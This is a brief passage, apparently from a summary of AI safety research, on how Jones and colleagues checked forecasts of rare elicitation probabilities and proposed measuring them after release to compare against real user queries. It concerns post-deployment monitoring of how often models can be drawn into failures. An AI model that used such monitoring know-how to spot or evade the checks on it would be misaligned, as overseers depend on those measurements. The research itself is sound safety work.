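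Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over the range where direct testing is practical, which is easy to do, but forecasts are meant to go beyond that range. They suggest continuing to measure the largest elicitation probabilities after a model's release. The developer can then compare the forecast with real queries and correct it as use grows. This also tests whether the original queries resembled real ones, though some of the evidence may come only from failures in use.
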